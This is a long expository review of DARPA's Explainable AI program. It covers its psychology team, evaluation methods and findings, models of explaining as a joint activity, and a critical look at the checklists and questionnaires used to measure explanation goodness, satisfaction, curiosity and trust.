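The timetable limited what the psychologists could contribute. They had a year to summarize the psychology of explanation, with a draft due after six months. But developers had to describe their first ideas for an explanation display in their proposals and demonstrate working systems after six months and again after twelve. The psychologists could suggest corrections to these designs, but the developers made most of the basic choices before getting their advice.

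### The computational model

DARPA gave the psychology team three main tasks: summarize the theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model, and validate the model against the developers' results. The team completed the first task. Its literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), covers what makes a good explanation and earlier attempts to build computer systems that explain and teach.

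The second, much more ambitious task was to build software that could predict how effective an explanation would be. If the software worked well, developers could use it to compare many designs quickly and test only the best on people. The team was to deliver it after two years, then show each year that it could predict how well the developers' explanations worked. Gunning told bidders that the government's evaluator would not test the software, so the team would have had to check its own predictions.

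By 2019, the program's schedule referred to a "theoretical" model instead of a computational one. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (*Applied AI Letters*, 2021), Gunning, Vorm and colleagues write that the computational model proved "a bridge too far" and that the team produced descriptive models instead. The best known is a diagram in which an explanation changes the user's mental model, which affects how well the user performs and when they trust the system. A developer can use it to decide what to measure, but not to calculate whether one display will help more than another.

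The psychologists' own account is a little different. In a 2020 conference abstract, *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mueller reports that he and his colleagues had developed a mathematical and computational model after all. It has two levels of learning, one where users adjust their mental model intuitively as they get feedback and one where they deliberately form and test hypotheses about the system.

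Both accounts may be right, because DARPA had wanted the model to make predictions about the developers' systems, and Mueller's abstract does not report any. Such predictions would be hard to make because the same saliency map might help a bird expert and mean nothing to a beginner. A model would need to represent the user's knowledge and task as well as the explanation.

### From common tests to separate studies

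DARPA had planned to compare the teams directly. Each team would choose its own test problem for the first 18 months, and in the remaining 30 months the evaluator would give all the teams the same problems. Gunning's 2017 update listed possible common problems, including strategy games, simulated driving and answering questions about images. DARPA later abandoned the common problems. Gunning and Aha already described the second phase as using problems that the developers and the evaluator had chosen together.

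The variety of systems probably made a common test awkward. One team's software identified activities in cooking videos, while another's flew simulated drones. If a good explanation depends on the user's job, a single test might also have favored whichever team's system suited it. But without a common test, the program could not establish which of its three strategies worked best, and each team largely designed the test of its own system.

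The Naval Research Laboratory also made the studies more consistent. With IHMC's help, it prepared a template for the first round of experiments. Separate groups would use the explainable system with all, part, or none of its explanations, and another group would use a standard system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the group that had all the explanations with the group that had none shows what the explanations add. The comparison with the standard system shows whether users would have been better off with an ordinary model, which matters if making a model explainable reduces its accuracy.

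The evaluators also used an Explanation Scoring System, which Gunning, Vorm and colleagues describe in their retrospective. It scored the design of the user studies, including the task, the choice of participants and the analysis. A well-designed study could therefore score well even if the explanation it tested was useless.

### What the studies found

The teams' studies had about 12,700 participants in total. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video. The other 10,800, or 85 percent, did the experiments on their own, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. This is a lot of testing for a program about machine learning, but most participants were probably not much like an intelligence analyst or a drone operator.

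Matt Turek, who managed the program in its later years, summarized the findings in *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021). Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. Turek also reports that measurements could change over time, which supports Hoffman's objection to rating trust only once, at the end of a study.

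The preference for explanations is weak evidence that they work, since people may like an explanation that misleads them. A study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested understanding more directly. Its system classified X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and explained each answer with example images chosen to teach users how it decided. Radiologists could then predict the system's answer better than they could identify the condition itself, so they had apparently learned something about the system. But to know when to overrule it, they would also have to recognize when its answer was wrong.

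Gunning, Vorm and colleagues also report evidence against the assumed trade-off between explainability and performance. They found that training a system to produce explanations can improve its performance, perhaps because the explanations give it extra information to learn from. Turek gives figures for a related technique, Guided Zoom, which uses explanation methods to check whether a classifier's first guess relies on the same kind of visual evidence as it used in training, and corrects the guess if necessary.

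| Images | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% correct | 85.0% correct |
| Dogs | 86.9% correct | 88.3% correct |
| Aircraft | 87.5% correct | 88.9% correct |

These gains amount to between 11 and 15 percent fewer errors. They show that explanation methods need not reduce accuracy, and that the downward slope on Gunning's graph is not a general rule. But Guided Zoom does not require users to understand anything, so the figures do not show that a network can be both more accurate and easier for people to understand.

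The result closest to the critics' ideas came from the University of California, Berkeley, where researchers built self-driving software that could take people's advice as written rules. Turek reports that advice made the simulated car safer and increased users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. Christoffersen and Woods had asked for machines that people can redirect as well as observe, and this finding suggests that redirecting them matters to users. But DARPA's goal was appropriate trust, and Turek does not report whether users trusted the car less in situations where it still drove badly.

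### The psychologists' assessment

Clancey (2019) was more critical in *Critical Thinking about AI and Explanation*, a talk he gave halfway through the program. He said that what counts as an explainable model depends on what the person is doing, and that the program's first phase had not considered this. Someone with a few seconds to act needs a different explanation from someone with a week to plan. He said explanation is "not just a module", and he wanted researchers to study the whole work system, test prototypes with the people who would use them, and simulate how those people work before deciding what to explain.

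Clancey's example was the Boeing 737 Max 8, which had crashed twice in the previous year. He argued that an explanation module would not have prevented the crashes, and he blamed how manufacturers and regulators design, certify and teach automation. He did not analyze the accidents in the talk, so the example is more an illustration than evidence. Even so, DARPA's experiments could not have shown whether better explanations would help a crew in that position, because the researchers took the design of the work as given.

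Clancey also thought AI researchers had forgotten what they once knew about explanation. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that diagnosed infections, could explain to users how it had reached a conclusion and why it was asking for a piece of information. Its developers used these explanations daily to find mistakes in its rules. In its call, DARPA acknowledged this work but described such systems as too expensive and too brittle for the real world. Clancey replied that the systems' methods of modeling cause and effect were still useful.

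After the program, Clancey and Hoffman developed the historical argument in *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which compares XAI with intelligent tutoring systems, programs that use AI to teach. They argue that researchers on tutoring systems had learned a great deal about explanation that applies directly to XAI and had run into many of the same problems. Unlike an XAI system that shows every user the same saliency map, a tutoring program typically keeps track of what a student seems to understand, picks the next problem or hint accordingly, and succeeds if the student gets better at the subject.

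DARPA had not ruled out teaching. In its call, it asked for displays that users could question further, although it said it was not interested in research on modeling users for its own sake. The Rutgers team chose its examples using a theory of teaching, and Berkeley planned explanations that took account of the user's beliefs. These ideas were in the teams' early plans, so they are not evidence that the psychologists changed the program's direction.

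DARPA's way of judging explanations shows clearer signs of change. In 2016, it expected developers to use fully automatic measures often and experiments with people only occasionally. By 2019, Gunning and Aha were writing that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps users, and that measuring this requires experiments. They also wrote that summarizing a system's inner workings is not enough to explain it, a criticism of the old expert systems that had not appeared in the call.

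The program also produced some tools for exploring a system over time. XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag*, a catalog of the program's software, includes a procedure called After Action Review for AI, in which subject experts work systematically through an AI's reasoning to find its faults. *Explaining autonomous drones* describes a project led by the research company PARC, in which users had to decide which of two AI-controlled drones was better for a mission. The explanations drew on experiments that tested what each drone was good at, so they were closer to a description of the drones' competence envelopes than to a justification of one decision.

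The work around the system changed much less. DARPA had asked for an explainable model with an explanation interface, and most teams built that. The managers' main findings concern how a user responds to such a system, and barely cover the user's colleagues, training or other duties. In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023) were still asking developers to match explanations to users' goals, including goals that change during the work.

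Testing explanations with people, which DARPA insisted on, did not become standard practice either. At a 2025 seminar, Simone Stumpf looked back at the aims of 2016 and said that many XAI systems are never evaluated with people (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025, *Explainability in Focus*).

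## Explaining as a joint activity, 2017 to 2021

The psychologists in DARPA's program thought most developers had started from the wrong idea of what an explanation is. In their 2018 paper on metrics, Hoffman and colleagues write that being an explanation is a property of an interaction, "not a property of statements." Whether a statement explains anything to a user depends on the user's needs, what they already know and, above all, what they are trying to do. A developer who adds a saliency map to a classifier instead treats the explanation as an output, complete once it appears on the screen.

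This is partly a claim about what "explain" means. It would be odd to say that textbooks explain nothing because they can't respond to the reader. The 2018 paper itself includes a checklist for judging an explanation from its text alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) instead reserves "interpretation" for relating a model's output to the system's purpose and the user's goals, and treats explanation as a separate requirement.

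The rest of the claim is empirical and matters more to a designer. It implies that the same text or picture can give one user a good mental model and another a bad one, so nobody can fully judge it without studying the user.

### What people ask

Hoffman and colleagues list ten questions that lead people to seek an explanation, and match each to a goal.

| Question | What the user wants |
|---|---|
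| How do I use it? | To get the main task done |
| How does it work? | To feel they understand the system in general |
| What did it just do? | To feel they understand one decision |
| What does it achieve? | To know its functions and uses |
| What will it do next? | To trust it because they can observe and predict it |
| How much effort will this take? | To feel effective and finish the task |
| What do I do if it gets it wrong? | To avoid mistakes |
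| How do I avoid the failure modes? | To reduce errors |
| What would it have done if x were different? | To satisfy their curiosity about the system |
| Why didn't it do z? | To satisfy their curiosity about one decision |

A saliency map may help answer the third question and perhaps the last. It is little help to someone asking what to do when the system is wrong, which is as much about their job as about the software.

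A weakness of the list is that several of its goals are feelings. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) warn that people can overestimate how well they understand complex systems, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth. More explanation may only make the system seem more trustworthy to them.

People also want explanations before anything has gone wrong. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-experts, participants wanted explanations both after unexpected predictions and when they were new to the system and deciding whether to trust it. For these purposes they often chose information about the quality of the AI's decisions, such as its performance. A printed figure could supply much of that information without any interaction.

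### From the literature to real cases

The team began with a literature review. In the 2019 conference slides *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, Hoffman puts it at 591 items and then 152 more, from classical philosophy to human factors. One experiment in the review directly supports the claim about goals. As Mueller and colleagues report there, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo showed in 2016 that a learner's goals determine what counts as a good explanation.

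The claim about knowledge comes largely from research on conversation. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share. A speaker who explains something the listener already understands may give the false impression that the listener has missed something, so part of explaining is choosing what to leave out. In the 1990s, Ford and Brézillon were among the first to describe explanation by computers as cooperative problem solving.

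The review also draws on coactive design. Team members maintain common ground by updating each other, watching for signs that it is breaking down, and repairing it. On this view, a machine explains itself for much the same reason a teammate does, which is to stay predictable to the others. This links the group's argument about explanation to its argument about autonomy.

The group presented its ideas to computer scientists in four essays called "Explaining Explanation". In the second, *Explaining explanation, part 2*, Hoffman, Mueller and Klein (2017) survey experiments on causal reasoning. They report that it takes many forms and serves many purposes, and argue that myths about it had shaped work in philosophy, psychology and computing.

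Researchers had paid much more attention to explanations as sets of statements than to the activity of explaining. Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, therefore used existing records to examine 73 cases of people explaining things to others. They were most interested in explanations of complex systems and technologies. They concluded that, besides offering a statement, an explainer has to take account of the learner's perspective and knowledge and find out whether the learner is satisfied.

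### Local and global explaining

The cases led Klein and colleagues to two models. One of them, local explaining, addresses why a device did something surprising. Suppose a car brakes hard on an empty road. The driver is surprised because she expected something else, so the explainer first has to find out what she expected. If she thinks the car brakes only for obstacles, telling her that the radar can mistake a metal sign above the road for a stopped vehicle helps. If she knew that, but has driven under the same sign for months without trouble, she may need to hear about last week's software update. The explainer then checks whether she is still surprised, and tries again if she is.

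Global explaining is about how a device works, and it doesn't have to start from a surprise. The explainer builds an account that the learner can use later. For the car, that account would cover how the radar and computer determine when to brake. Examples can show how the system normally behaves. Failures can then show its limits, and they help most when the learner already knows what normal behavior looks like.

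It is harder to know when to stop a global explanation, because there is no single puzzle to solve. The learner may be satisfied too early because of the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands how something works.

In many of the 73 cases, people used particular incidents to illustrate how a device works in general, and used general rules to explain particular incidents.

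A 2020 master's thesis by Lamia Alam, which Mueller, Veinott and colleagues summarize, offers some experimental support for the distinction. Her participants used a simulated AI that made medical diagnoses. Local justifications made them more satisfied with the AI's decisions at the time, while global explanations affected how well they thought they understood the AI at the end of the study. Explanations affected trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the AI was making errors or changing its diagnosis. These results concern participants' ratings and do not show that anyone made better decisions.

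A serious problem with relying on surprise to prompt explanations is that people who notice nothing wrong don't ask for them. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explaining*, observe that people happily use GPS, machine translation and search engines without needing explanations. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* used GPS this way for 34 hours, and nothing about the positions it gave surprised them, so they had nothing to ask. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues want machines to recognize situations that are likely to surprise users, but that would not have helped here. The officers needed a bridge system that would interrupt them even when they saw nothing odd.

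Klein and colleagues also found that people hold mistaken beliefs about how explaining happens and what kinds of explanation help people learn. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues reject several such beliefs held by XAI developers.

| Belief | Their answer |
|---|---|
| An algorithm can deliver a finished explanation | The explainer and the user have to reach common ground |
| Users simply absorb what the system shows them | Users try to work out the AI for themselves, whatever it shows them |
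| The system should always display an explanation | People often need one only when something surprises them |
| One explanation is enough | Users may need another when the system or its data change |
| Making the algorithm visible is enough | Users may see how it works and still not understand it |
| More information means more understanding | It may increase trust without improving understanding |

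### Abduction

*Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller, 2020) describes what the learner does while trying to understand. Its model comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's idea of abduction, reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Peirce had in mind a longer process than the single inference logicians often call abduction, in which a hypothesis is judged probably true because it explains the facts better than any other. Hoffman and colleagues divide Peirce's process into five steps. The driver's case shows how they work.

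| Step | The driver |
|---|---|
| Observe something surprising | The car brakes on an empty road |
| Think of possible explanations | A faulty radar, an animal she missed, the sign overhead |
| Judge how plausible they are | She sees no animal in the mirror, and the radar has worked all day |
| Settle on one | The sign |
| Extend it, but be ready to give it up | She watches what the car does at the next sign |

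The third step need not involve calculation. In *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues describe judging plausibility as gauging whether it makes sense that an event could have happened as it did.

Hoffman and colleagues point out that Peirce's steps are consistent with the Data/Frame model, although the steps are more or less linear and the model has loops. The steps also resemble the group's Plausibility Cycle, in which a surprised person builds a story, notices gaps in it, tries to fill them and tests the result. The agreement is less impressive because Klein and Hoffman helped create both of the newer models, and the group synthesized the five steps from remarks across Peirce's writings.

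Hoffman and colleagues recommend tools that let users explore an AI, discover when it works well or badly and why, and share what they find. They quote the AI researcher Roger Schank, who wrote in 1986 that "being told an answer can often be a waste of time", because people learn from the questions that come up while they work it out.

They also say their analysis explains why some XAI projects do better than others. Their reason is that most systems explain only individual decisions. But they do not compare successful and unsuccessful projects, so their explanation remains a guess.

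### One mistake explained twice

Suppose a ranger uses an image classifier to sort photographs from cameras along a river. The classifier labels an otter as a beaver, with a score of 0.81. The ranger asks why and gets a heat map, also called a saliency map. A bright patch covers the animal's tail and a pile of gnawed sticks just behind it.

The ranger would also have used the tail to identify the animal, since an otter's tail tapers and a beaver's is flat. She concludes that the classifier relied on the right part of the photograph but made a mistake because the tail was blurry, and she decides to double-check blurry photographs. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto propose that people reach conclusions like this because they project their own beliefs onto an AI and interpret its explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given.

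Now suppose that the system, or a colleague who knows it well, first prompts her to say what she expected. She says an otter, because of the tail. When the tail is painted out to test its effect, the classifier still labels the animal a beaver, with a score of 0.79. When the tail is restored and the sticks are painted out, it labels the animal an otter. She then sees photographs of another otter beside gnawed sticks and a beaver on a bare bank, and correctly predicts that the classifier will get both wrong. She now knows to check its labels when a photograph shows gnawed sticks or an animal on a bare bank.

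The heat map was accurate, but she drew the wrong lesson from it. Her answer in the exchange showed which comparison she needed. But if most rangers look at the tail first, a designer could find that out once and put the edited photographs in the display for everyone. The display may then provide some of the benefit of a conversation.

### Miller's account

Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, reached similar conclusions from social science research. His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) argues that most XAI developers rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and reviews what is known about how people explain things to each other.

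Miller found that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They pick out one or two causes from a very large number and find causes more helpful than probabilities. They also explain as part of a conversation, allowing for what they think the other person believes. The psychologist Denis Hilton had already combined some of these ideas in *A conversational model of causal explanation* (1991), which emphasizes contrasting cases and the constraints of conversation.

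The ranger wants to know why the classifier chose beaver instead of otter. By Miller's account, a good answer would mention the sticks and leave out both the score of 0.81 and the thousands of smaller influences on the result.

Miller is an ally of the group. He thanks Klein and Hoffman for their comments on his paper, and he wrote the fourth "Explaining Explanation" essay with them and Clancey. But a developer can apply much of his account when writing a single message, by guessing what contrast the user has in mind and naming the main cause. The group puts more emphasis on what users work out for themselves. Miller comes closer to this view in a later chapter, where he calls a decision explainable if someone can understand the reasons for it and how to change the inputs to get a different answer. He adds that a person should be able to construct the explanation.

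### Scale, records and evidence

Interaction takes time. If the ranger's cameras take 5,000 photographs a week and the classifier mislabels 8 percent of them, discussing each of the 400 mistakes for three minutes would take 20 hours. But she does not need to discuss them all, because what she learned about the sticks applies to many photographs, and she can pass it on to other rangers.

In 2020, building a machine that could hold such a conversation was the harder problem. Hoffman and colleagues conceded in their paper on abduction that adding meaningful dialogue and reasoning about the world to XAI seemed "a bridge too far". Language models have since made dialogue much easier to provide, though their fluent answers can still be false.

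Nirenburg and colleagues doubt that dialogue is enough. They argue that human-centered researchers have identified what users need but cannot provide it while committed to machine learning, because machine-learning systems are usually black boxes. They propose a hybrid of machine learning and explicit knowledge. Their objection is strongest when users need to know how a system reached its answer. The ranger learned something useful without knowing this, by changing the photograph and seeing how the answer changed.

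Some people need an explanation that doesn't change with the listener. A bank's regulator, for example, may want to compare the bank's reasons for refusing a loan with its reasons in other cases. Tailored explanations are poor evidence for this. They could also be more manipulative, since a system that can predict what a person expects may be more persuasive. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) proposes a "nutrition label" for explanations, with a statement of purpose and standard measures such as accuracy and faithfulness. It also argues that an explanation has to suit its audience. A bank could do both by keeping a fixed record of each decision and having someone available to answer questions about it.

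The group has much less evidence that interaction itself improves understanding. The 73 cases show how people explain things, but not whether another method would have worked better. Mueller and colleagues accept that strong conclusions require testing in real work, with the people who will use the system.

In one useful experiment, half the participants would question an AI about its mistakes, and each of the others would watch a recording of one of those conversations, including the images. Everyone would then predict how the AI would classify new images. If those who watched predicted as accurately as those who asked the questions, developers could concentrate on choosing good examples and comparisons, and worry less about letting every user question the AI.

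## Checklists and questionnaires for judging explanations, from 2018

To compare ways of explaining an AI, researchers need to measure how well each one works. Hoffman and colleagues proposed a set of measures in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, the 2018 paper in which they argued that an explanation is an interaction. Two of the measures, a checklist and a questionnaire, are for judging the explanation itself. Others cover the user's curiosity, trust, mental model and performance.

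### The measurement model

The measures follow a model the group diagrammed for DARPA's program. In it, good and satisfying explanations improve the user's mental model, which in turn improves their reliance on the AI and their performance. Users start with a rough mental model from their first instruction, and practice also improves it.

Each step in this chain is a hypothesis, and measuring the steps separately can show where an explanation fails. If users are satisfied but can't predict what the AI will do, the explanation has probably given them a false sense of understanding. If they can predict the AI but do no better at their job, the explanation may have covered something the job doesn't depend on.

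The model fits poorly with the group's view that people and machines work out explanations together, because its user mostly receives them. The group has admitted this. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the journal version of the paper, calls the model "deficient" as psychology. In *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues call it a "spoon feeding" model that leaves out the user's effort to make sense of the AI. The model is still useful for deciding what to measure.

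### The Goodness Checklist and the Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues distinguish explanation goodness from explanation satisfaction. Independent researchers judge an explanation's goodness from its text or display alone. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system after using it.

The checklist for judging an explanation's goodness has seven yes-or-no items, and people who did not build the system should fill it in. To measure satisfaction, users rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Totals range from 8 to 40, and a user who is neutral about every statement scores 24.

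The two sets of items are nearly identical, so any disagreement comes mostly from who is answering and what they know. Suppose the ranger's image classifier came with this explanation: "The system compares each photograph with patterns it learned from 40,000 labeled pictures and names the animal that fits best. It is right 92 percent of the time. Check any label with a score below 0.70." The table paraphrases the items and shows how a researcher and the ranger might answer them.

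| The explanation... | Researcher (checklist) | Ranger (scale) |
|---|---|---|
| helps me understand how the system works | Yes | 4 |
| is satisfying | Yes | 2 |
| has enough detail | Yes | 2 |
| is complete | Yes | 2 |
| tells me how to use the system | Yes | 3 |
| is useful for my goals | No such item | 1 |
| shows how accurate the system is | Yes | 4 |
| shows how trustworthy it is (checklist) or when to trust it (scale) | Yes | 1 |
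| **Total** | **7 of 7** | **19 of 40** |

The researcher has read a clear, specific text. The ranger has just found an otter labeled a beaver with a score of 0.81, and the advice about low scores would not have helped her catch the mistake. A developer who used only the checklist would think the explanation was finished.

Neither instrument has an item about whether the explanation is true. The accuracy item is about how accurate the AI is, and an explanation can give the right error rate while misdescribing how the AI works. The omission is strange because truth is a criterion in the group's own sources. Hoffman (2019) put "veridicality or fidelity" first on a slide of criteria from the literature, and XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist* also describes good explanations as accurate about what they explain.

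XAITK adds that data on the checklist's reliability "would be of value". Two judges could easily disagree about whether a text has enough detail, and a developer who asks only one judge would not discover the disagreement.

### The validation of the Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues tested the Satisfaction Scale in three ways. They began with content validity, or how well a scale's items represent the concept it measures. At a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers, 35 people rated each of nine draft items as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Fifteen called themselves computer scientists and three called themselves psychologists, so the people rating these items about user satisfaction were mostly people who build the systems.

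The content validity ratio, which Lawshe introduced in 1975, summarizes such ratings. If N people rate an item and n of them call it essential, the ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2). It is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does.

Hoffman and colleagues used a looser version, in which n also includes the people who called the item useful. Suppose 18 of the 35 raters call an item essential, 10 call it useful and 7 call it unnecessary. Lawshe's ratio is 0.03, which means the raters are about evenly split on whether the item is essential. The looser ratio is 0.60. If raters chose among the three answers at random, the looser ratio would still average about 0.33, because two of the three answers count in the item's favor.

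The average ratio was 0.60 for the computer scientists, 0.57 for a group labeled "others", and 0.43 for both people with doctorates and self-described researchers. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the lowest acceptable average, so the two 0.43 averages fall short. They still call the agreement "reasonably high", given their fairly large sample. A larger panel needs a smaller majority to rule out chance, but that argument depends on using Lawshe's stricter count.

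They then dropped a draft item about irrelevant details, which many raters had found confusing. It was the only item where agreeing counted against the explanation. Without it, a user who agrees with everything out of politeness gives any explanation the maximum score of 40.

The second test was of internal consistency, or how similarly people answer items that are supposed to measure the same thing. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86, which is good by the standards in Razin and Feigh's analysis of trust questionnaires. Razin and Feigh recommend an alpha of at least 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one, but below 0.95, or even 0.9, because a very high alpha suggests that the items repeat each other.

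But an alpha of 0.86 does not fit the average correlation of 0.71 between pairs of items given in the same sentence. If the items vary by similar amounts, alpha depends only on the number of items and their average correlation. Eight items with an average correlation of 0.71 would have an alpha of (8 × 0.71) / (1 + 7 × 0.71), or about 0.95. An alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation of about 0.43. The lower average would be better for the scale, since Razin and Feigh recommend an average between 0.15 and 0.50.

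Hoffman and colleagues also do not say whose answers they used. If they used the 35 ratings from the DARPA meeting, the result shows that experts were consistent about how necessary the items are, not that users were consistent about how satisfied they feel.

The last test was whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. A few experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones give directions. The researchers wrote bad versions that were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements. Eight students and junior researchers at IHMC, where Hoffman works, rated the explanations.

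| | Good explanations | Bad explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 42.75 | 30.00 |
| Standard deviation | 3.40 | 11.46 |

A mean of 42.75 is impossible on the final scale, which has a maximum of 40. The nine-item draft goes up to 45, so the raters probably used that, although Hoffman and colleagues write that they tested the version that came out of the content validity study. On nine items, the good explanations averaged 4.75 per item, and the bad ones averaged 3.33, which is slightly better than neutral.

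The reported effect size, a Cohen's d of 1.5, is consistent with the table. Cohen's d is the gap between two means divided by the typical spread of the scores, here 12.75 divided by about 8.5. By the usual conventions, 1.5 is a large effect.

The reported results of the significance test are inconsistent. Hoffman and colleagues used an analysis of variance, whose F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the variation expected by chance. They report an F of 0.455, with 1 and 6 degrees of freedom, and a p-value below 0.08. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of explanation really score the same. An F of 0.455 would give a p-value of about 0.53, which is no evidence of a difference. An F of 4.55 would give about 0.077, so they probably misplaced a decimal point. Their description of the analysis also mentions two topics, although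 they had prepared three.

Even the corrected result misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With eight raters, this is only weak evidence against the scale, and the large effect is encouraging. But Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the two validity studies "show that the ES scale is valid", which is much too strong a claim for a pilot test of this size.

### Later versions and rivals

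The 2023 journal version leaves these figures out of the section that presents the scale and does not correct them. The table in that section has seven items instead of eight, omitting the one about when to trust the system, so the scale would run from 7 to 35.

Researchers have continued to use the eight-item version, sometimes with new wording. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) keeps the item on judging when to trust the model and when not to. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants instead rated whether the explanation let them know how trustworthy the system was. This change turns a judgment about particular situations into a judgment of the system overall. A forecaster who knows that her hail program works well over the plains but poorly over the mountains could strongly agree with the first version and hesitate over the second. Anyone comparing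 scores across studies should therefore check the wording and use the average per item instead of the total.

Other researchers have written their own questionnaires, including the ten-item System Causability Scale, which Andreas Holzinger and colleagues published in 2020. *Measures for explainable AI* describes the scale as a mixture of goodness and satisfaction, but Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues classify it as a measure of satisfaction in a paper from the same year as *Measures*. If the people who distinguished goodness from satisfaction have trouble applying the distinction, other researchers probably will too.

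*Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023) reports a more thorough check of a rival questionnaire. After a pilot study, its developers revised the items and used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people answer alike. They also compared people's answers with quantitative measures of the explanations. The 2018 validation included neither step. Schrills (2024) objects more fundamentally that most XAI researchers have users rate the explanation directly, and prefers to ask users how well the system lets them stay aware of the information it is processing.

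There are now enough ways to evaluate explanations that organizing them is itself a research project. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews these methods and provides a framework for them.

### Measuring curiosity and trust

The 2018 paper also includes a short curiosity checklist, which a user fills in each time they ask for an explanation. It lists six possible reasons, and the user ticks all that apply:

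- to know what the AI just did
- to check that they understand the AI correctly
- to know what it will do next
- to know why it did not make another decision
- to know what it would have done if something had been different
- to find out what they missed, because the AI surprised them

A system could use the answers to choose what to explain. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest measuring the depth of the user's curiosity by the number of items ticked, though someone with a single urgent question may be more curious than someone who idly ticks all six.

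They studied curiosity because an explanation can suppress it. Users may give up if they get too much detail, have no easy way to ask questions, or feel embarrassed by how little they know. But the checklist goes only to people who have asked for an explanation, so it misses those who have stopped asking.

*Motivated to learn*, a set of five studies of why explanations feel satisfying, reports more hopeful results. In the first two studies, people were more satisfied with an explanation when they thought they had learned something useful from it, and more satisfied people were then more curious. So being satisfied with an explanation does not have to stop people from trying to understand more. But people's impressions of what they learned could be wrong.

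On the trust scale, users rate eight statements about the AI tool from 1 to 5. The statements cover whether users are confident in the tool, whether it is predictable, reliable and fast, whether they feel safe relying on it, whether they are wary of it, whether it performs better than a novice, and whether they like using it to make decisions. Most of the items come from a scale that Cahour and Forzy published in 2009 after studying drivers learning to use cruise control.

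Some of the items are odd choices for a group that wants trust to depend on the situation. The reliability item includes the sentence "I can count on it to be correct all the time," but a user who understands any real AI well should disagree with that. Speed is also a strange sign of trust, since a fast machine can still be wrong.

Hoffman and colleagues did not test this scale. They argued that it must be reliable and valid because its items overlap with those of older scales that had done well. Razin and Feigh set a stricter standard, in which a questionnaire's developers define the concept, have experts review the definition, and show in a large enough sample that the items measure it. They observe that established researchers tend to keep using the questionnaires they know, while many others write their own, which makes results hard to compare. Even so, after combining results from the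 best-tested questionnaires, they conclude that researchers are converging on an account of what trust in machines consists of.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested the Hoffman scale using answers from 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other, where either the car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian or the chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown. Participants rated the AI after each video, and the table shows their average scores on the five-point trust scale.

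| | AI that worked | AI that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.55 | 1.73 |
| Self-driving car | 3.14 | 1.65 |

The scale clearly separated the good AI from the bad, and a factor analysis supported the view that its items measure one thing. Alpha was 0.95, high enough by Razin and Feigh's standard that some items may be redundant. These results are far better evidence than the argument from overlap. But the test was easy, because almost any question about trust would separate a chatbot that gets the color of the sky wrong from one that doesn't. The participants also only watched videos, whereas Hoffman and colleagues intended the scale for people with considerable experience of the tool.

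Scharowski and colleagues also tested the most widely used trust questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Hoffman and colleagues took their item about being wary from it. The questionnaire's items fell into two groups, one for trust and one for distrust, so Scharowski and colleagues criticize the Hoffman scale for measuring only trust. A low score on that scale could come from someone who has good reason to distrust the AI or from someone who knows nothing about it, and a developer would want to treat these two people differently.

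### Satisfying but false explanations

The most serious objection to the Satisfaction Scale is that a persuasive explanation can score well even if it is false. One of the bad explanations in the 2018 test was that computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up all previous hurricanes and choosing the path that storms from the same place have taken most often. This is clear and plausible but wrong, because computers use a mathematical model of the atmosphere. A reader who does not know this could reasonably agree with most of the eight statements. The bad explanations' ratings averaged slightly better than neutral, with a wide spread, which suggests that some of the raters did.

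The ranger could make the same mistake. The classifier relies on the gnawed sticks, but if she read on the display that it recognizes beavers by their flat tails, she would probably be satisfied, because that is how she recognizes them herself.

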